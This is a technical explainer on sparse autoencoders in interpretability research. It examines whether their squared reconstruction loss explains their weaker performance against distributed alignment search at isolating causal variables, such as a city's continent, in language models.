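# Reconstruction loss in sparse autoencoders and the causal variables that tasks depend on

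## What are sparse autoencoders being compared with, and what is the claim?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. After 2023, sparse autoencoders became one of the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

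Sparse autoencoders have also had a run of poor results. Researchers often want to change one fact inside a model without affecting anything else, and sparse autoencoders usually do this worse than methods trained with examples of what the change should accomplish. One possible explanation is that sparse autoencoders are trained mainly to rebuild the model's internal states with small squared error, and the details that most affect this error may not be the ones a task depends on.

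Judging that explanation requires some background on both sides of the comparison, which one example can provide. It comes from *RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), a benchmark for finding and separating facts inside language models. Given the prompt "Paris is on the continent of", a language model continues with "Europe". A researcher then interrupts the computation partway and replaces part of the model's representation of Paris with the matching part of its representation of Tokyo, recorded while the model was reading "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", the replaced part encoded the continent. The researcher then makes the same replacement under the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the replacement changed the continent without changing the language, whereas "Japanese" would mean it changed the language too.

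### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Huang and colleagues studied Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. They edited the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, at the last token of the city's name. The model probably gathers much of its information about the city there.

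Researchers look for a concept such as "continent" in directions, which are fixed patterns across all 4,096 numbers in an activation. An activation can have more or less of a given direction. Looking for the concept in a single number, which researchers call a neuron, mostly fails because one neuron takes part in many concepts, each of which is spread over many neurons. A handful of directions together span a subspace, which might encode a city's continent.

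Only 4,096 such directions can be perpendicular to one another. Superposition is the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active on any one token. If models do work like this, it makes sense to search for more directions than there are dimensions, with only a few in use at a time, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

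### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

Call the activation x. An encoder turns it into a long list of strengths f, one for each latent, and sets negative strengths to zero. A decoder then adds up the latents' directions d, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

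loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between x and x̂. Without it, the latents would not have to carry any information about the activation, and could all be zero. The other term penalises the sum of all the latents' strengths, and a larger λ drives more of them to zero. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the loss would not favour the meaningful ones. Instead of using a penalty, a TopK sparse autoencoder keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

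In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small, where each activation vector has 768 numbers. Each dictionary started with 46,080 latents. In one of the standard dictionaries, about 69 latents were active on a token on average, a measure called L0.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder and no sparsity minimizes squared error by performing principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Researchers accordingly report a dictionary's quality as explained variance, which is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The FVU is the reconstruction loss divided by the total variance of the activations.

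Neither term of the loss involves the language model's output. A reconstruction error of a given size adds the same amount to the loss whether it changes the model's output from "Europe" to "Asia" or doesn't change it at all.

### Causal variables and interchange interventions

The methods that sparse autoencoders are compared with start from a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For the city prompts, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write this hypothesis as a small causal model in *MIB*, a later benchmark that includes part of RAVEL. In this causal model, the text determines the city's country, continent and language, as well as which of these attributes the prompt is about. The output is the value of that attribute. Each of these quantities is a causal variable, and the effect of changing one can be worked out by hand. If the continent is set to Asia, the answer to "Paris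 is on the continent of" becomes "Asia", while the answers to prompts about country and language stay the same.

An interchange intervention tests whether the language model contains anything that plays the same role. The researcher runs the model on the Tokyo sentence and records the values of some chosen features at the city token. They then run it on the Paris prompt, overwrite the same features with the recorded values, and run the remaining layers. If the output matches what the causal model predicts, this is evidence that the chosen features carry the variable.

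Taking feature values from another real input has an advantage over adding noise or setting features to zero, because every feature receives a value it takes on in practice. But ordinary text may never produce the resulting combination, for example an activation that represents Paris in every respect except that its continent is Asia.

None of this determines which features to swap. Distributed alignment search and learned masks select them in different ways, and much of the argument about sparse autoencoders depends on that difference.

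### Learning the subspace, or choosing from a fixed list

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the features themselves. Call the activation on "Paris" p and the activation on "Tokyo" t. The researcher chooses a number k and starts from k random perpendicular directions of length one, which form the rows of a matrix W. Swapping along those directions gives a new activation:

p′ = p + WᵀW(t − p)

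Multiplying by WᵀW keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. So p′ agrees with Tokyo inside the subspace and with Paris everywhere outside it. The model finishes its run from p′, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the counterfactual answer, the one a correct swap would produce:

loss = −log P("Asia" | p′)

Gradient descent adjusts W to make this small over many pairs of cities, while the language model's weights stay frozen. Mueller and colleagues used about 30,000 examples. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces with k from 32 to 2,048, out of 4,096 dimensions, and for most attributes the larger ones scored better. Mueller and colleagues fixed k at an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions.

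In Huang and colleagues' plain DAS, every training example is of the "Asia" kind, so the loss does not penalize W for also capturing Tokyo's language. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) trains its basic version the same way. Huang and colleagues found that swapping the subspace plain DAS learned for any city attribute tended to change the continent and time zone too. Their multi-task version adds prompts about other attributes, whose correct answers stay the same after the swap. Mueller and colleagues take their training labels from the causal model, which still gives "French" for a prompt about Paris's language when only its continent has changed.

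A sparse autoencoder offers no W to adjust. Its directions are already fixed when the task arrives, and the only choice left is which latents to swap. A learned mask makes that choice. In the form that Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) give in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, every latent i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and its strength after the swap is a blend:

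fᵢ′ = (1 − mᵢ) fᵢ(p) + mᵢ fᵢ(t)

Training adjusts the numbers mᵢ with the same cross-entropy loss as DAS, on the same sort of counterfactual answers, and a gradually falling temperature pushes each one towards 0 or 1. Both methods therefore use counterfactual supervision, but the mask uses it only to select among latents that were learned without it. If a dictionary has a latent for Paris and a latent for Tokyo but none for Europe, the mask can swap the city latents or leave them alone, but training the mask cannot create a latent for Europe.

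There is a second limit, which comes from imperfect reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder's x̂ is never quite x, so writing x̂ back into the model would damage it before anyone had edited anything. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by adding the reconstruction error of the Paris activation back in. A little algebra then gives the whole edit:

p′ = p + Σᵢ mᵢ (fᵢ(t) − fᵢ(p)) dᵢ

Like the DAS formula, this one starts at p and moves some way towards t. DAS can move along any directions that help, but the masked edit can move only along directions in the dictionary. The edit therefore leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to capture about Tokyo and keeps the corresponding part of Paris.

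Masks work on any fixed list of features, including raw neurons. That gives a useful control: the same mask and the same training data, with the dictionary taken away. (Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did no better than the neurons.)

Huang and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders less help than this. They trained linear classifiers to predict an attribute from the latents, then swapped the latents the classifiers gave weight to. This selects latents that correlate with the continent, which need not be the ones that change the answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the general point that a stronger association between a latent and a behaviour does not imply a larger effect when someone intervenes on the latent. Some of the deficit in Huang and colleagues' results could therefore come from how they chose the latents rather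 than from the dictionary.

### Cause, isolation and disentanglement

Huang and colleagues score an edit in two ways. For a target attribute such as the continent:

- The cause score is the share of cases in which a prompt about the target attribute gets the other city's answer after the swap.
- The isolation score looks at prompts about each of the other attributes, takes the share of cases in which the original city's answer survives, and averages over those attributes.
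- The disentanglement score is the average of the two, ½(cause + isolation).

The crudest edit available, replacing the whole activation on "Paris" with the whole activation on "Tokyo", shows why it helps to use both. It removes everything the model had stored there about Paris, so the continent becomes Asia, as intended, but the language also becomes Japanese and the country Japan. Here is how that edit would score in an ideal case, compared with doing nothing and with a perfect edit.

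| What the edit swaps | Continent prompt | Language prompt | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Europe | French | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| The whole activation | Asia | Japanese | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| The continent only | Asia | French | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So 50 is the baseline score, which an edit gets without separating anything. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, swapping the whole activation scored between 45 and 53, averaged over layers, for the three city attributes and two language models. The same swap scored about 40 in Huang and colleagues' tests, presumably because swapping the full activation at one token does not always produce the right answer. Results can also fall between the rows of the table. When Huang and colleagues widened the set of swapped features from about 1% of the available dimensions to about 50%, the cause score generally rose and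 the isolation score fell.

A score of 100 may be out of reach for any method. A city's country determines its continent, so changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe requires a combination that no real city has. Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried, as were latitude and longitude. The difficulty may come from how the model stores cities. If so, it would be unfair to count it as a failure of a dictionary.

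### The claim, in four links

Braun and colleagues gave the clearest early statement of the case against squared error. They argued that a feature's importance for the reconstruction loss may not match its importance for what the network does, so a sparse autoencoder may waste much of its limited capacity on features that hardly matter. They added that if activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, minimising squared error would find them all and the mismatch would do no harm. Their objection therefore depends on there being more candidate features than latents to represent them.

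Applied to the gap between sparse autoencoders and DAS, the argument has four links:

1. Squared error favours content that is frequent and has high variance.
2. The attributes that tasks use, such as a city's continent, carry little of that variance.
3. Dictionaries trained on squared error therefore lack clean latents for those attributes.
4. This lack is the main reason that sparse autoencoders trail DAS.

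People tend to assert the whole chain at once, but each link needs to be tested separately because one can hold while the next fails.

Even if squared error favours high-variance content, it does not follow that the continent is low in variance. RAVEL's cities span only six continents, compared with 158 countries, and such a broad distinction might separate the activations widely. DAS also worked best with large subspaces, which is some evidence against the continent being a single low-variance direction, although a subspace's number of dimensions does not determine its share of the variance. Even a small share might not distinguish the continent from other variables. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that in some models up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which leaves little variance for nearly everything else such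 a model represents.

Even if the continent carries little variance, a dictionary might still learn it. Once some latents capture the large, common patterns, the rest can lower the loss further by capturing smaller ones, and a dictionary with 46,080 latents for 768 dimensions has many latents available for this. A dictionary could also lack a clean continent latent for reasons unrelated to variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Paris, for example, is always in Europe. Because many other cities are in Europe too, it may still be possible to separate the two features, but the difficulty would remain however much variance the continent carried.

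Finally, even if clean latents are missing, most of the shortfall against DAS could have other causes. DAS trains a new subspace for each variable, using the same kind of intervention that the benchmark later scores, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a general-purpose dictionary trained without reference to variables such as continent. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had specified, which a test like the Paris one does not measure. Imperfect reconstruction, poor selection of latents and the restriction to single directions are other possible causes.

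DAS can also be improved on. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that, in a competition built on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a non-linear extension of DAS raised the average score for the continent variable in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84. They warn that a sufficiently flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. If that happens, a dictionary that captures only what is in the model should not be expected to close some of the gap between sparse autoencoders and the top-scoring methods.

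One recent result casts some doubt on the last link in particular. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides activations into many regions and gives each region its own small subspace. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained only on activations, without task labels or the model's output. With a learned mask choosing among its features, it beat large sparse autoencoders at locating causal variables and often came close to DAS. Its objective is the likelihood of the activations, not squared error, so the reconstruction loss could still explain why sparse autoencoders do worse. But the result makes it harder to believe that a method must use the model's output to do well on these tests.

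## What does squared reconstruction error make a dictionary learn?

The first of the four links is the claim that squared error favours frequent, high-variance content. Much of this follows directly from the loss.

### The cost of leaving a feature out

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction u of length one, and suppose for now that the directions are perpendicular. On a given token, feature i has a strength aᵢ, which is usually zero:

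x = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

If a dictionary reproduces every feature except feature j, its error on each token is the missing piece aⱼuⱼ, whose squared length is aⱼ². When feature j is active on a fraction p of tokens, always with magnitude m, the average over all tokens is

cost of omission = p·m²

(The decoder's constant b can supply the feature's average value, which lowers the cost to p(1 − p)m². For rare features the difference is negligible.)

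If a dictionary leaves out a feature that is active on 5% of tokens with a magnitude of 4, perhaps one that marks computer code, the average squared error rises by 0.05 × 4² = 0.8. Leaving out a second feature that is active on 1% of tokens with a magnitude of 2 adds only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. If there is room for only one of them, including the code feature gives the lower loss. This is true even if the second feature determines whether the model answers "Europe" or "Asia", because squared reconstruction error doesn't measure a feature's effect on the model's output.

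A dictionary is limited both in its total number of latents and in how many can be active on a single token, and a feature's frequency matters only for the first limit. When the total is too small, leaving out a feature with frequency p and magnitude m adds p·m² to the expected reconstruction error. When more than k features are present on a token, a TopK dictionary loses least by keeping the k largest, regardless of how common each one is elsewhere. A penalty on the latents' strengths works in a similar way. For one feature of magnitude m, the best latent strength f minimises (m − f)² + λf, which gives f = m − λ/2, or zero if m is below λ/2, however common the feature is.

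The second limit may matter more for facts about cities. On the last token of "Paris", the continent competes with everything else the model stores there, however rare city names are in ordinary text. Feature occlusion occurs when a stronger concept at the same place keeps a dictionary from learning a causally relevant one.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) derives a more general version of the omission cost. It replaces the sparse autoencoder with any reconstruction that can use only a limited number of directions, and the squared-error cost of dropping a principal direction is then proportional to its variance. The paper compares this with the damage to linear readouts, which are predictors fitted to the activations, for instance to predict the continent. That damage levels off as the variance grows. If a direction's variance is ten times the penalty that keeps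 the readout's weights small, multiplying the variance by 100 also multiplies the squared-error cost by 100, but raises the readout cost only from 0.83 to 1.00.

In this simplified setting, squared error and an objective designed to keep information readable rank directions in the same order if every possible readout counts equally. Both therefore drop low-variance directions first. The ranking changes only if someone gives particular readouts more weight, which requires knowing which tasks matter.

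### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to check on real activations whether dictionaries follow the formula. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them, with strengths that varied around 1. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the artificial data.

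TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries differ mainly in how they limit activity. BatchTopK applies TopK's rule across a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token separately. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, below which it stays off. Matryoshka dictionaries are nested, and each smaller one must also reconstruct the activation by itself.

Korznikov and colleagues measured recovery by comparing each true direction with the nearest latent's direction. They did this once with all features equally frequent and once with long-tailed frequencies, where the most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

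| Feature frequencies | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.9% recovered | almost none recovered |
| Long-tailed | 43% recovered | 7–9% recovered |

In the long-tailed case, all four explained about 71% of the variance and recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Magnitudes followed the same distribution for every feature, so a feature's share of the variance was roughly proportional to its frequency. The range of frequencies implies that the most common 8% of features held about 55% of the variance and the most common 43% held nearly 99%. A dictionary could therefore miss more than half of the features and lose about 1% of the variance.

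This is good evidence for link 1, but it does not fit the simple version of the argument. The formula p·m² predicts which features are left out when latents are scarce, and these dictionaries had a latent available for every feature. A more likely explanation is that rare features add so little to the loss, and appear so seldom, that the dictionary hardly learns them during training. The result also casts doubt on Braun and colleagues' concession that the mismatch would do no harm if the true features formed a small, finite set. The set here was finite and small enough for the dictionary to hold, but training still did not find most of it.

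Explained variance stopped at 71% even for TopK, although the features it recovered could have accounted for nearly all of the variance. Most of the remaining error must therefore involve features the dictionary did find. The likely cause is overlap between feature directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.1, and with 20 features active the overlaps add up to noise nearly half as large as a single feature. This is far from the perpendicular directions that the derivation assumed.

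### Why the way of enforcing sparsity matters

With equal frequencies, p·m² is the same for every feature, so a bias towards frequent content cannot explain why three of the four architectures failed. Those three still explained roughly 67% of the variance, but for BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. All four architectures minimise the same squared error, so the difference must come from how they enforce sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

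There are many such alternatives. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the algebra for the linear case. If the columns of a matrix W are perpendicular directions of length one, and Q is any rotation among them, then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The rotated directions therefore reconstruct every activation exactly as the original ones did. But if one original direction encoded the continent, the rotation can spread that information over several directions, so that no single latent represents it. Only the restriction on active latents can rule out the rotated directions.

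A toy experiment in Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) suggests that what a dictionary learns depends heavily on the sparsity restriction. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of them, dropping the 10 least important. Bal then trained TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on the network's activations. With 4 latents active at a time, the dictionaries recovered all 22 features. With 13 active, the reconstruction loss was 34 times lower, but they recovered only 11% of the features. On average fewer than two features were active at once, so the extra latents mostly gave the dictionary more ways to rebuild the same activation. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the 13-latent dictionary recovered 18 of the 22 features when Bal retrained it with different numerical settings. But weakening the sparsity penalty in another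 kind of dictionary also reduced recovery, from 77% to 15%.

Explained variance can still be a useful measure. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set whose features are correlated. With sparsity fixed at 20 active latents, the architectures that explained more variance also matched the true features better. The order was the same on both measures: TopK (90% of variance explained), JumpReLU (84%), BatchTopK (80%) and Matryoshka (77%). TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model. There, TopK dictionaries with partly random, frozen weights came about as close to the fully trained TopK dictionary as the equivalent dictionaries did for other architectures.

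The sparsity term also affects what a larger dictionary does with its additional latents. Some may go to the missing features whose omission adds the most reconstruction error, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger dictionaries may also learn narrower combinations of concepts that a smaller one already had, because this lets them describe an activation with fewer active latents. Adding latents therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will learn the low-variance features.

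### Features that overlap

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out which features a dictionary shrinks or loses when feature directions overlap. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The optimal dictionary reconstructs this activation perfectly, but it assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second shrinks to a fifth of its true strength and the third is lost.

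The activation contains only the difference between the two opposed features, so no method that looks at the activation alone, supervised or not, could tell 1.0 and 0.8 apart from 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues found that the features that interfere most with others are recovered worst, and that the problem disappears when features are so sparse that they almost never occur together. Their theory assumes that all features have the same frequency and distribution, and it leaves out the sparsity penalty. It therefore identifies a way to lose features that is unrelated to their variance, but it does not show that rare features are the ones lost.

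Opposed directions also explain why some latents trained on Bal's toy network never switched on when the feature they matched was present. In the dictionary that recovered all 22 features, this happened to two latents, although their directions matched almost perfectly, with cosine similarities above 0.999. The network had stored each of these features on the same line as another feature, pointing the opposite way, and the dictionary had learned one latent for each line. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so it responded to only one of the two features. In the 13-latent dictionary, 3 of the 18 recovered features had the same problem. (The 77% in Bal's abstract comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 matched pairs, including those too poorly aligned to qualify as recovered.) These cases, which Bal calls "causally inert", show that a matching direction is weak evidence that a latent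 tracks a feature. They do not illustrate the gap between variance and causal effect, because the features were not low in variance.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Real activations offer a much more extreme test of the variance argument. Many language models have massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often including the first. They attract attention from other tokens, which the model seems to use as a place to direct attention when it has nothing better to attend to. As a result, a single direction, the first principal component, can hold nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan split the fraction of variance unexplained accordingly. If w is the first component's share of the variance, then

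FVU = w · FVU(first component) + (1 − w) · FVU(everything else)

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89%. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. They left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, but this added only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the total unexplained fraction. The dictionaries therefore still explained 99.96% of the total variance.

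This seriously undermines explained variance as a metric, but it is weaker evidence about what the dictionary learned. FVU divides the error by the total variance, which changes the score but not which dictionary has the lowest loss. Once a dictionary reproduces the first component accurately, that component also contributes little to the loss. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, less than 0.3% of the remaining error lay along it, so nearly all of the loss that training could still reduce came from other directions.

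Delisle and Tan tested whether the first component could still do harm by using up latents. They found that only 38 to 106 latents in each dictionary, about 1% of those that were ever active, jointly rebuilt it. They also tested this more directly by removing the first component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Here are the results for five of their models.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Rest unexplained, standard training | Rest unexplained, component removed | Reduction in error |
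|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.8% |

Removing the direction that holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2 cut the remaining error by 2.2%, much less than expected if high variance in one direction generally crowded out other content. The reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9% in every model except Qwen.

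Qwen seems to differ because of the limit on active latents per token, which Delisle and Tan set at 64. On the 1–3% of tokens with unusually large activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least slightly along the first component in all three models they examined this way. On ordinary tokens, about 3 did in GPT-2, 1 in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen. The threshold for counting a latent was low, so some of these latents may mainly have encoded other things. Still, removing the component reduced the error on ordinary tokens by about 15% in Qwen, compared with 2% in GPT-2 and less than 1% in Pythia-1.4B. Ordinary tokens are presumably the relevant ones for a task about cities.

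In separate runs on GPT-2, removing the first component lowered the unexplained share of the rest from 14.9% to 14.4%. Doubling the number of latents lowered it to 13.1%, and doubling the number active per token lowered it to 11.3%. These dictionaries were small, with 3,072 latents in the standard version, but the comparison suggests that the limit on active latents raised their error far more than the dominant direction did.

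Delisle and Tan also tried editing the model's behaviour to change a sentence's verb from "is" to "are", or the reverse, by copying in the values of five latents from a sentence with a different subject. They chose the five from the 50 latents that damaged the model most when set to zero. This edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they left out the latents that helped rebuild the first component and chose from the next 50, success rose to 9%, 32% and 4%. They had not retrained anything, so the useful latents must already have been in the dictionaries. Dictionaries trained without the first component did about as well, at 7%, 38% and 2%.

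These results suggest that the dominant direction distorts measurement more than learning. It inflates the explained variance and makes useful latents easy to miss when they are ranked by the damage done by removing them, but outside Qwen it has little effect on what the rest of the dictionary learns. Even the distortion is small in some widely used dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the unexplained share of variance outside the first component is typically 2–5% higher than the overall unexplained share. OpenAI rescales each activation before training, which keeps massive activations from dominating.

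Squared error also doesn't determine which latents a dictionary uses to reconstruct the first component. One aligned latent works as well as several partly aligned ones whose other parts cancel, and in the same experiments, dictionaries trained from different random starting points learned different sets of latents. In GPT-2, only 6% of the 50 most important latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in another. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the latents' strengths, that share rose to 95%, while the reconstruction error outside the first component changed by less than 1%.

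Other high-variance content besides the first component also gets latents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These often come in pairs with opposite directions, so the dictionary uses two latents to cover one line. Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of them help to rebuild directions that have a large magnitude but little direct effect on which token comes next. These directions resemble the imagined code feature, which was irrelevant to the answer but would add a lot of reconstruction error if left out. But removing some of them changed how certain the model's predictions were, so they do have a function. A latent that contributes nothing to one task may therefore still represent something the model uses.

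### Do causal variables carry little variance?

Link 2 says that the attributes tasks depend on account for little of the variance. There are two obvious ways to test it. Take a subspace that DAS has found for some variable, with the matrix W from the previous section, and compute

share of variance = E‖W(x − x̄)‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over ordinary text. Then take a dictionary's reconstruction x̂ and compute its error inside the same subspace:

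FVU in the subspace = E‖W(x − x̂)‖² / E‖W(x − x̄)‖²

The first number would show whether the variable has low variance, and the second whether the dictionary reconstructs it worse than other content. Measuring them requires no new training. Neither seems to have been published for DAS or linear probes, even though the wider argument depends on both.

Any such measurement should be compared with the share expected by chance. A random subspace with an eighth of the dimensions holds an eighth of the variance on average. Mueller and colleagues used DAS subspaces of that size, so a share of 10% would be unremarkable, and only a share well below that would support link 2. A DAS subspace may also include directions that don't affect the output, in which case its share would overstate the variance needed to represent the variable.

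The indirect evidence is mixed. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, looked for a direction that carries each number when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two. At the position of the second number, the top principal component of the residual stream encoded that number, and swapping it changed which number the model chose. So at least one causal variable lay along the direction of greatest variance. They needed DAS to find a direction for the first number, which an attention head copies to the same position, because the principal components of the head's output did not have the required causal effect.

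Even the favourable half of that result is hard to apply to dictionaries. Hindupur and colleagues computed the components from 2,000 prompts that were identical except for the two numbers, so the numbers accounted for much of the variation. A dictionary learns from ordinary text, where the same direction might account for only a tiny share of the variance. Conversely, a variable that stays almost constant in a set of test prompts could vary a great deal elsewhere.

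*Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes an experiment on preference tuning, a stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. The researchers copied activations from a tuned model into the original one, keeping only the leading components. At layer 9, four components with about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly the whole effect of the tuning. The other 85% of the variance made little difference, which fits the claim that variance can be a poor guide to causal effect. But the content that mattered was still in the leading components, which a method driven by variance would capture first.

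The closest thing to a measurement of error inside a task subspace comes from artificial data. Deshpande put weaker features into a chosen subspace and tested how well linear readouts of those features survived reconstruction. The median distortion of the readouts was 0.176 after ordinary training. Adding a loss term that gave weight to that subspace reduced it to 0.133 without increasing the overall reconstruction error. Ordinary training had therefore distorted the weak features more than necessary, and the total error barely reflected this. Link 2 depends on the same being true of attributes such as a city's continent, but here Deshpande had made the features weak himself.

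Squared reconstruction error can favour learning a continent over a city. Suppose a model has one direction for "in Europe", which is active for every European city, and another for "Paris", which is active for only one. Omitting a direction adds an error of p·m², where p is how often the direction is active and m is its magnitude. If the magnitudes are equal, this error is far larger for "in Europe", so a dictionary short of latents should learn that direction before "Paris".

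## Why would a dictionary learn entities instead of their attributes?

Once a dictionary has enough latents for individual cities, the sparsity term can make it learn "Paris" where a smaller dictionary would learn "in Europe", leaving it with no usable latent for a city's country or continent.

### Forty cities in eight countries

Suppose a model represents 40 equally common cities, five in each of eight countries. Its activation on a city's name is the sum of an identity vector of length 3, unique to that city, and a country vector of length 1, shared with the four other cities in its country. All 48 vectors are mutually perpendicular, so every activation has a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10.

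One dictionary that rebuilds these activations perfectly has 40 latents, one per city. The Paris latent points along Paris's whole activation, identity and country together, and has a strength of √10, or about 3.16. A second, equally accurate dictionary has 40 latents for identities and eight for countries. It represents Paris with two active latents, with strengths of 3 and 1, for a total of 4.

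The reconstruction loss doesn't favor either dictionary, but the sparsity penalty favors the first, because it is 3.16λ for the first and 4λ for the second. The penalty also shrinks the strengths slightly, but for small λ the order stays the same. A TopK dictionary with k = 1 also favors the first, but through the reconstruction error. The second dictionary would have to drop the country, which gives an error of 1, while the first would lose nothing.

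The difference grows with more attributes. If the activation also contained perpendicular vectors of length 1 for language and continent, one city latent could reconstruct the whole activation with a strength of √12, or about 3.46, while separate attribute latents would require four to be active at once, with a total strength of 6.

The relative lengths of the vectors don't affect this choice. With a country vector of length 3 and an identity vector of length 1, the total would be 3.16 for a single city latent and 4 for separate country and identity latents. The dictionary would still learn cities even if the country held most of the variance, so low variance cannot explain this choice.

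Variance does matter when latents are scarce. With eight latents and one active per token, the lowest error comes from one latent per country, pointing along the average activation of its five cities. This gives an average squared error of 7.2, compared with 8 for a dictionary that has one latent for each of eight cities and none for the rest. Each additional latent can lower the error by 0.225 by separating another city from the others in its country, and the error reaches zero at 40 latents.

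| Dictionary | Active latents | Total strength | Squared error | What a Paris-to-Tokyo swap can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cities | 1 | 3.16 | 0 | The whole city |
| 40 identities, 8 countries | 2 | 4 | 0 | The country alone |
| 8 countries | 1 | 1.67 | 7.2 | The country and a little of the identity |

Swapping the city latents has the same effect as swapping the whole activation, so the cause score is 100 and the isolation score is 0. A learned mask cannot fix this, because neither city latent separates the country from everything else.

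The eight-latent dictionary does much better, although it leaves 72% of the squared length unexplained. If the researcher adds the reconstruction error back, the swap exactly replaces France's vector with Japan's and keeps four-fifths of Paris's identity vector.

A stronger sparsity penalty would not make a dictionary prefer countries. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare the cost of one latent per child concept with the cost of a single latent for their shared parent, when the penalty is a fixed charge λ per active latent. If k children are present in one activation and each has a distinctive part of length α, the parent alone is cheaper when

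λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

When only one child is present, the right-hand side has no finite value, and the parent alone never gives a lower loss. This case applies to the last token of "Paris", which normally refers to one city.

### Feature absorption

In the example, a country never appears without one of its cities. Real text also mentions France by itself, so learning a latent for France can help the dictionary reconstruct activations. That latent might then be active on "France" and on small French towns but not on "Paris", because the Paris latent already represents the country. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption.

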